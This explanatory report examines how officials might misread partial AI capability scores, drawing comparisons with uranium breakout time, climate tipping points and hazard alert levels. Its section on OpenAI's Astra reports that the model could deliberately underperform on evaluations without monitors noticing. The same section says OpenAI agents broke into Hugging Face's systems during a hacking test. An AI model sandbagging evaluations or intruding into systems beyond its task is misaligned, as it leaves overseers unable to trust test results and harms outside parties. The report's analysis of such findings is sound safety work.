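Participants did give uncertainty some weight. In another part of the experiment, they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers put 8.4 percentage points less of the money into cash transfers. An official might likewise be wary of an imprecise AI result, such as a time horizon with a very wide interval, but still treat it as more precise than it is.

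National security officials may be among the people who would have to act on a hacking or bioweapons threshold. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman surveyed about 1,900 of them from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. His paper, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), adds that they were especially prone to accepting false statements as true, and that the public has similar biases. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments.

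A tendency to accept false statements can make people too alarmed about AI or not alarmed enough. An official with this tendency might believe that a model can break into a power company's network when it can't, or believe a developer who wrongly says its model is harmless.

### Numbers that contradict an opinion

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish city councillors a simple problem. At one school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, while at another, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but the first had more satisfied parents. Some councillors saw a similar problem about road maintenance.

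When the schools or road services had neutral names such as "School A", 73 to 77% of the councillors chose correctly. Other councillors saw the same numbers with one provider labelled public and the other private, a contested choice in Danish politics. Among them, 84 to 98% of those whose views best fit the correct answer chose it, compared with only 38 to 61% of those whose views it contradicted most. A similar survey of 1,006 Danish citizens found effects that did not differ significantly from those among councillors.

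More evidence didn't correct the bias. In a third experiment, councillors compared public and private rehabilitation services using one, three or five rows of figures, all favoring the same provider. When the private provider did better, councillors' opinions influenced their answers more with five rows than with one, the opposite of what Baekgaard and colleagues had expected. When the public provider did better, extra rows made no significant difference.

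Staff who advise decision-makers have the same problem. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, using a table in which the obvious shortcuts, such as comparing only two of the four numbers, lead to the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% read it correctly, but only 45% did when the same numbers were about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. When the minimum-wage table contradicted their views, staff with the strongest views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those with neutral views.

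Requiring politicians to justify their conclusions may not help them read results much more accurately. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) tested whether Danish local politicians and members of the public read figures about schools and elder care differently when they had to do this. The politicians resisted this attempt at correction more than the public did.

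AI regulation is also contested. If officials read AI results the same way, one who opposes new rules could take "40% of expert performance" to mean that danger is far off, while one who wants them could take it to mean that the threshold is close. A disagreement over the school figures could be settled by calculation, but here both officials could defend their reading, since 40% doesn't establish how far away the threshold is.

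### The same facts in different words

Banuri and colleagues also asked their participants to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. Some read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 22% chose the second treatment. Others read that 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would. In this group, 65% chose the second treatment.

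The change in wording therefore moved the result by 43 percentage points. The difference was 50 points in the original experiment with college students, so the professionals did only slightly better.

Politicians may do worse than the public. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports that wording had a larger effect on Canadian members of parliament than on 515 Canadian citizens who answered the same problem. *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, which tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, found them at least as prone as other people to common decision-making errors. But the studies reviewed in *In a league of their own* range from those that find mostly similarities between politicians and the public to those that find mostly differences.

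A tester could likewise report one AI run as "the model completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps" or "the model failed to complete the attack", and both can be true. The disease experiment suggests that officials could react very differently to these two descriptions, but it can't show which would lead to the better decision.

### What officials read about AI

Summaries for policymakers simplify AI results, which sometimes makes the results hard to compare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in their summary that AI agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that take a human programmer about half an hour. Around the same time, Fox told policymakers in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the best models could solve tasks that take people eight hours or more. Someone who read only these two claims might think one of them had to be wrong.

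The success rate probably explains much of the difference. Fox used METR's 50% time horizon, which he defined later in the article, next to a chart for 80%. The half-hour figure looks like an 80% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% horizons were about a fifth as long, which gives about 27 minutes for GPT-5. Fox also included a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Neither "can solve" nor "reliably" is a good guide for an official deciding what to delegate or defend against. "Can solve" may mean failing half the time, and if the half-hour figure is an 80% horizon, "reliably" means failing one time in five.

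Fox advised policymakers to pay more attention to the slope of METR's chart than to the latest point on it. That is sensible for judging how fast models are improving, but an official can't learn from the slope where on the chart a dangerous capability lies.

Bengio and colleagues gave policymakers a more general warning about test results. They called AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail on others that seem easier, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A high score on expert questions therefore doesn't mean that a model can handle every simpler step of an attack, nor does failure on a simple task show that the model is harmless. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to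 serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

In a foreword to the same document, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, acknowledged that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk had "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". This shows general caution about the numbers, but not how he would interpret a particular score.

After the Astra models completed the Zero Energy cyber range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability". That fairly describes the jump from no successes to success on every attempt, but a reader who saw only the headline wouldn't know the test's limits. The centre had reviewed the range's design, so it was unlikely to overlook them.

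### Advisers and justified doubt

Senior officials seldom have to interpret a test result alone. A good adviser can explain what a score measures and correct a minister's first impression. But Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often lack time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like the experiment's participants, who showed the biases too.

Toma and Bell point out that real funding decisions can take months or years, involve several people and have much higher stakes than a survey. In practice, officials might therefore respond more to a programme's impact than they did in the experiment. Banuri and colleagues tested part of this idea with 81 economists from the British aid department, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the skewed table rose by 12% in pairs, though some of the gain could have come from seeing the problem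 twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording in the disease problem.

Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps most when a problem has a right answer that one person can show the other. An adviser can easily show a minister that 22 of 32 steps is 69%, but they would find it much harder to settle by discussion whether a model at 69% is close to a capability threshold, especially if neither knows which steps the model failed.

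Officials may also have good reasons not to react strongly to a developer's figures. In the standard model of rational learning that Vivalt and Coville use, the weight a person should give a new result is

weight = variance of the earlier belief ÷ (variance of the earlier belief + variance of the result)

Suppose an official expects a model to score 20% on a fair test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer reports 40%. If the official thinks the report's error also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the weight on the report is 100 ÷ 200, and the estimate should rise to 30%. If the official suspects that the developer's choice of tasks and scoring adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the weight falls to 100 ÷ 600, and the estimate should rise only to about 23%. An observer could then think the official had ignored the evidence.

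California's official advice gives some reason to doubt that policymakers read such results more accurately. Governor Gavin Newsom requested a report on AI policy from three academic and policy leaders. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told state officials that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation and that the industry was opaque in key areas. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, including third-party assessments.

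An official who distrusts a developer's score should consider a wider range of possibilities in both directions, rather than assume that the model is weaker than reported. A developer with a commercial interest might exaggerate what its model can do, but poor elicitation can make the score too low.

### A direct test

The experiments are good evidence that working in government doesn't by itself protect people from misreading numbers. They are weaker evidence about how officials read partial AI scores, because valuing an aid programme or comparing two schools is a different task from judging how close a model is to a threshold. They also don't show whether officials would usually think a model was closer to the threshold than it is, or further away.

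A direct test could borrow the design of *What policymakers want* (2026), which varies details such as a study's sample size and asks policymakers which programmes they would recommend. Officials would instead read a short briefing about an unnamed AI model. The briefing could use AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 attack steps in The Last Ones and never finished in ten attempts. One group would read that the model completed half the attack, another that it never completed the attack, and a third both facts and an earlier model's result.

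Everyone would then estimate the chance that the next leading model would finish at least one of ten attempts, and say whether they would require stronger safeguards now. In this case, that model was Claude Mythos Preview, which finished three. The researchers would need many such cases, including some where the next model barely improved, because otherwise the most alarmed participants would always look the most accurate. Members of the public and professional AI testers should answer the same questions for comparison.

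The briefing should also attribute the result to either the developer or a government institute, chosen at random. An official with reasonable doubts about developers would react more to the same figure if it came from the institute. An official who simply misunderstands what "half the attack" means would probably make the same mistake with either source.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose 40% of those who read one wording would require safeguards, compared with 50% of those who read another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 officials per wording, or 770 in total. At the 13% response rate that Toma and Bell achieved, they would have to invite about 5,900. If a sample the size of Toma and Bell's were split between two wordings and each official answered one question, the study could reliably detect only differences of about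 20 percentage points or more.

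## How do other fields report distance to a threshold?

Nuclear analysts, climate scientists and disaster agencies reported distance to dangerous thresholds long before AI developers did. Nuclear analysts have an advantage over the others because they can calculate how much of the uranium enrichment work a country has already done.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the type of uranium atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Most power reactors need about 5% U-235, while weapon designers prefer 90% or more. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to separate out the slightly heavier U-238.

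A country that has enriched uranium to 20% U-235 has done about nine tenths of the work of reaching 90%, even though 20 is less than a quarter of 90. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms and loses none of those 7, it has to remove 860 atoms of U-238 to reach 5%, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%.

The work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, so engineers use a formula. They measure the work in separative work units (SWU), starting from a "value" for uranium in which the share of U-235 is x:

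V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The work needed to make one kilogram of product is then

work = V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Here F is the kilograms of feed and W the kilograms of waste per kilogram of product. The plant can't create or destroy U-235, so F is (product − waste) ÷ (feed − waste), using the share of U-235 in each, and W is F − 1. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% U-235 left in the waste, making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 20% takes 49.25 kg of feed and leaves 48.25 kg of waste. The work is 0.8 + 278.5 − 240.6, or 38.7 SWU.

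The same calculation gives 194.6 SWU for a kilogram at 90%. A plant that starts from 20% uranium needs about 4.55 kg of it to make that kilogram. Enriching those 4.55 kg to 20% already took 176.2 SWU, so only 18.4 SWU remain. The table repeats the calculation for other levels.

| Level of enrichment | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Work already done (SWU) | Share of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
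| 0.7% (natural) | 224 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 125.6 | 65% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 139.1 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 176.2 | 91% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 190.1 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 194.6 | 100% |

In enriching uranium to 90%, about the first four percentage points take 71% of the work, and the 30 points from 60% to 90% take about 2%. NTI's public infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) likewise states that reaching 5% takes 70% of the effort.

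The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that uranium enriched to 60% is already good enough for a nuclear explosive, though the weapon would be heavier or less powerful than one made with 90% uranium. So 90% isn't a physical cut-off, and a government that waited for it before worrying would be using the wrong threshold as well as the wrong scale.

### Breakout time

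Nuclear analysts turned to "breakout time" because an official who knows that a country has done 91% of the work still doesn't know how long the rest will take. Breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it decided to. Analysts typically assume that one bomb requires 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 12 months to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, 34 days from 20% enriched uranium and 8 days from 60% enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 old centrifuges, each with a capacity of at most about 1 SWU a year, and to a small stock of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated the resulting breakout time at about 12 months, close to the result of this simple calculation.

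Politicians liked the figure because it measured how much time they would have to intervene. During the negotiations, US Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year, according to the think tank FPRI (2015). Congress then judged the deal largely by that number. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) describes how supporters praised the 12 months as a success while critics complained that it was too short.

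But a country with enough uranium gas for a bomb still has to turn the gas into metal, build the rest of the weapon and fit it to a missile or another means of delivery. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimates that these steps take another 6 to 18 months, and Holdren estimates a month to a year for making the weapon itself. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb. People who confuse breakout time with the time to a bomb will think a bomb is closer than it is.

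A headline can encourage this mistake. *Iran's Breakout Timeline Has Reached Zero* (Brookes, Phillips and Hermanson, 2022) meant that Iran could have enough uranium for a weapon within a few weeks of deciding to make it. A reader who saw only the title might easily conclude that Iran could have a bomb that day.

Breakout time can also make a country look less dangerous than it is, because it covers only the route through inspected sites. Crisis Group pointed out that US intelligence expected Iran to use a secret plant if it decided to build a bomb, as most countries seeking one had tried to do. An agreement could lengthen the breakout time at inspected sites without making a secret plant less likely.

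Breakout time is also less exact than it looks. Experts using the same inspection data reach different estimates because they disagree about how well the centrifuges work, how quickly Iran could rearrange them and how much material it would waste. In 2020, estimates ranged from three to six months. Analysts disagree even more about the later steps. In its *Response to Bulletin Iran article*, the Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks Iran's programme, accused an author in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of wrongly assuming that Iran would proceed as China once had.

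The same institute also publishes a score for the overall threat from Iran. When it raised the score from 151 to 157 out of 180, the new total included 30 points for short breakout time and 29 for hostile rhetoric. If each of the six categories has a maximum of 30, the breakout score couldn't have risen even if the time had become shorter. Adding the categories also assumes that a point of rhetoric is as dangerous as a point of enrichment capacity, though there is no formula for converting one to the other.

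Breakout time also doesn't measure whether a country wants a bomb. Iran's was under six months for the four years before 2015, but Iran didn't build one. It later enriched uranium to 60% and had about 440 kg at that level before the American strikes of June 2025. American and Israeli officials had shared intelligence before those strikes but assessed the programme differently. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes this partly to different assumptions and tolerance of risk.

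The formula is still accurate, but since then outsiders have lacked the data to use it. Holdren wrote in May 2026 that it was impossible to say how long Iran would need, because nobody had publicly established how much uranium it could still reach or how many centrifuges had survived. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough 60% uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

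### Games with a hidden threshold

Climate scientists have no such formula. They use "tipping point" for a critical threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganizes, often abruptly or irreversibly. One example is the possible collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. One estimate is that it would collapse at 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4°C to 8.0°C (cited in van Westen, 2026).

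Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how scientific uncertainty affects cooperation. They had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, without mentioning climate change. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15 on average. Players could announce non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand.

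When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference. In the other 20 groups, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and all 20 groups missed it. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of reaching it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. The players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but contributed only about half as much.

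The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide. One more expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 ÷ R. Buying the chip is therefore worthwhile for a selfish player only if

15 ÷ R ≥ 0.95

which means that R can be at most 15.8. With a range of 10 chips, the extra chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer, while with a range of 100 it is worth only €0.15. The group as a whole would still gain from buying it, since all ten members share the lower risk.

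Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then compared ranges on both sides of that line:

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
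| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Halving the uncertainty would therefore help little if the range stayed on the wrong side of the line. Scientists also tend to narrow such ranges gradually, after countries have already formed habits of cooperating or not.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning that arrives halfway through a ten-round game, which 240 participants played in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120 to reach the threshold, while others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In round 6, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

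At the $120 mark, 90% of the groups with a known threshold would have been safe, compared with 30% of those with no warning, 40% with the wide warning and 70% with the narrow one. With ten groups in each condition, chance could explain the difference between 30% and 70%. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but only 20% of the groups that received it raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

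Players in these games knew the probabilities. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they didn't know them, which is closer to the real situation with many climate thresholds. An uncertain threshold still seems to help, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with one than with no threshold.

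### The dispute over "tipping points"

Some climate researchers think the term "tipping point" does harm. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "point" suggests more precision than the science supports. In some models, the AMOC collapses in one run but survives in another with the same emissions. In that case, there is no exact threshold for scientists to find through better measurement.

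Kopp and colleagues also worry that people confuse policy targets with physical thresholds. Interviews and surveys suggest that many participants in the 2017 climate negotiations confused the two. Governments agreed on the 1.5°C target for several reasons, including the economic harm from warming and the protection of vulnerable places. No known catastrophe begins at exactly that temperature. People who expect one may give up once warming passes 1.5°C, or stop trusting scientists when nothing dramatic happens.

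Tim Lenton, who co-wrote a much-cited 2008 paper on climate tipping points, replied that tipping points are real and that the critics had misrepresented his group's efforts, according to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*. Lenton and others had themselves acknowledged that scientists and the public perceive the subject differently, in *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points* (Stocker, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

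In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) would keep the concept but define it by what happens to the system rather than by a threshold. They point out that a system can tip long after it crosses a threshold, avoid tipping if it soon crosses back, or tip without crossing one. Ritchie (2025) likewise argues that the world could briefly exceed a critical temperature without tipping, so shortening the time above 1.5°C would reduce the risk.

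There is little evidence for either side's claims about how the term "tipping point" changes behaviour. In one experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite, people who read about tipping points didn't differ significantly from people who read about gradual warming in how controllable they thought climate change was. The critics have a stronger case on accuracy, because a single number for the AMOC threshold would hide a range so wide that the world could already be close to the threshold or still several degrees of warming away.

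### What "very likely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports probabilities in terms with fixed numerical meanings. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Its reports include these definitions.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. People interpreted both "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the table of definitions. Their answers varied a lot and were related to their politics and their views on climate change.

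Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought the answers closer to the IPCC's meanings. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and found the same pattern of errors and the same benefit from adding numbers. Many people still misread the terms, but the change adds only a few characters per sentence.

Giving a probability as a number only helps if scientists can estimate it. Kopp and colleagues object that the IPCC has used "low-likelihood" for some outcomes whose probability nobody knows well. Adding "less than 10%" to such a statement would make it clearer but possibly false.

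### Alert levels

Forecasters often use levels that tell people what to do as well as how bad things might get. In the United States, a tornado watch means that conditions favour tornadoes, so people should get ready. A tornado warning means that someone has seen a tornado or radar shows signs of one, so people in the area should take shelter immediately. Residents can act on either level without calculating how much closer to disaster a warning is than a watch.

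Japan's five volcanic alert levels also tell people what to do. At level 2 people should stay away from the crater, at level 3 from the mountain, and at level 5 they should evacuate. American levels describe the state of the volcano, and other officials decide whether to evacuate. That lets each town weigh its own circumstances, but residents need a second message before they know what to do.

A low alert level can create false confidence. When Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in September 2014 and killed about 60 people, it was at level 1, then labelled "normal". That meant monitors saw no clear signs of an eruption, but hikers could reasonably have thought it meant the volcano wouldn't erupt. The authorities later replaced the label with a reminder that the volcano is active.

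Authorities can also raise false alarms. In 1976, officials on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for months, and the large eruption they feared never came. The evacuation may still have been the right decision. If protecting people costs C and would prevent a loss of L in a disaster, officials should act when the probability of disaster is above C ÷ L. For example, if an evacuation costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If officials always evacuated at just over 5%, no disaster would follow about 19 times in 20.

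Such a policy works only if people keep responding. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of the rate didn't match the actual one. Both studies compared places that may differ in other ways.

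LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect by having participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants made worse decisions when the advice had a very high or very low rate of false alarms. Slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. A forecaster may therefore gain more by explaining how uncertain a warning is than by issuing slightly fewer warnings.

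Numbered levels have the same problem of uneven steps. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people who use North America's five-level avalanche scale. The most common view was that danger rises by equal amounts from one level to the next, but avalanche researchers think the increase gets larger with each level. People with less training and experience were more likely to see the steps as equal.

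People can misread hurricane categories in the same way. The categories run from 1 to 5 based on wind speed, and the US National Hurricane Center estimates that damage generally rises about fourfold with each category. A category 4 storm would then do about 64 times as much damage as a category 1 storm, not four times as much. The categories also don't account for flooding, so a slow, wet category 1 storm can be deadlier than people would expect from its category.

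### What carries over to AI

The enrichment formula works because amounts of separative work can be added together. A plant that has put 176 SWU into its uranium needs about 18 more to reach the threshold, whichever country owns it and however it got there. AI developers have no comparable quantity, so a model that scores 20% on a hacking test might need one more skill or a dozen to cross a capability threshold.

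Even a good formula for AI would cover only part of the route to harm. Breakout time is the nearest equivalent to a model's score on virology questions, because it describes one important ingredient of a weapon and people easily mistake it for the time needed to build the whole weapon. It also became a political target. Once Congress had settled on 12 months, the debate was about whether 12 was enough, and the steps that breakout time leaves out got less attention.

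The threshold games are a looser comparison. An AI developer knows where its own capability threshold is, because it wrote the definition, but nobody knows at what level of ability serious harm would begin. Several companies could remove one source of uncertainty by agreeing on the same written threshold, but their incentives would still differ from those in the games with a known threshold. Players in those games automatically lost money if they fell short, while a company that crosses an agreed line may gain customers. For climate, Barrett and Dannenberg suggested adding penalties such as trade restrictions, which the Montreal Protocol used to protect the ozone layer.

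Alert levels are easier to borrow, and AI companies' frameworks already tie some capability categories to safeguards. But weather forecasters issue thousands of warnings and soon learn which were false, so they can adjust when to issue the next one. AI developers have crossed few thresholds so far. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, it may never learn whether the safeguards worked, nobody attempted an attack, or the model couldn't have helped.

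## How do AI developers report closeness to a threshold today?

Developers usually report their conclusions about a threshold in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models at once, including unreleased ones. Both contain many test scores, but the conclusion is usually a short phrase such as "cannot rule out".

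### The usual phrases

The table shows what a developer claims when it uses each common phrase and what it normally does next. The details depend on the developer's framework.

| Phrase | What the developer claims | What it normally does next |
|---|---|---|
| A score alone, such as "76%" | The model got this result on this test | Nothing in particular |
| "Below the threshold" | The model lacks the dangerous ability | Keeps its existing safeguards |
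| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence doesn't show that the model lacks the ability | Often adds safeguards as a precaution |
| "Approaching" | This model or a successor may soon have the ability | Tests more often and prepares safeguards |
| "Met" | The model satisfies the written definition | Applies the safeguards that go with the threshold |

A developer takes the least risk by publishing only a score, because nobody can later accuse it of misjudging the danger. Saying that a model is "below the threshold" is a much stronger claim, and new evidence can prove it wrong. But that phrase covers both a model that is nowhere near the threshold and one that might cross it with a better prompt. Anthropic tried to separate these cases in its 2025 policy. Under that policy, it could release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, though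 the company still had to judge how far was sufficient.

"Cannot rule out" can mean that a model looks dangerous, or just that the tests were too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, because that would have required more hard tasks. But it also gave its best judgment that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. A reader who saw only the first finding might have been far more worried than METR was.

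### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model would reach the Critical threshold for hacking. This possibility was enough for OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, the company wrote on September 1. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks because its agents, which didn't include Astra, had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test.

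In the same September statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It cited the perfect ExploitBench score and the results on newer flaws discussed earlier, but the experts' tests more closely matched the definition of Critical. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. During the benchmark of newer flaws, it had found and used two more previously unknown flaws that nobody had asked it to look for.

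This is rule-in evidence of the kind described earlier, because Astra did a large part of what the threshold covers. A percentage score on a benchmark would have been much more open to dispute.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. OpenAI's summary of its finding corresponds to the first, about unknown flaws, and doesn't say that Astra meets the second, about planning and carrying out whole attacks. The first condition also requires success against "many" such systems, and the public examples are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had more evidence than it published, so the small number of public examples doesn't show that it was wrong, but outsiders had to trust its judgment that the examples would generalize. AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range gave them independent support for the finding.

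OpenAI's public summary also words the framework's first condition slightly differently. The framework requires the model to work "without human intervention", while the summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model could fit the summary's description even if a person occasionally stepped in.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model met the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, meeting the threshold means that the company must have strong enough safeguards, not that the model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI judged its safeguards strong enough. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it monitored the model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt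 had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time, so the access limits and monitoring matter a great deal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists further internal measures, including encryption of saved versions of the model and an alignment test that each model must pass before staff can use it. It also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Even so, the evasion result is a reason for more caution about future "below the threshold" findings, because a low score is weaker evidence of inability if a model can hide its ability well.

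### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research includes the doubling mentioned earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from something like faster growth in computing power.

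The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's findings, cites a footnote in Anthropic's policy that makes this distinction. Productivity can increase much more than progress does. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and many ideas fail however quickly someone tries them.

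METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE also quotes the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR had access to. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

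In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's description, "less than 2", was correct, but it would also have been correct for a speed-up of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then. METR called it an "early warning threshold", so crossing it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

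METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day in November. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 points a year after that. That makes progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

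The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if its scores understated that progress, the speed-up looks larger than it should. With a baseline of 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

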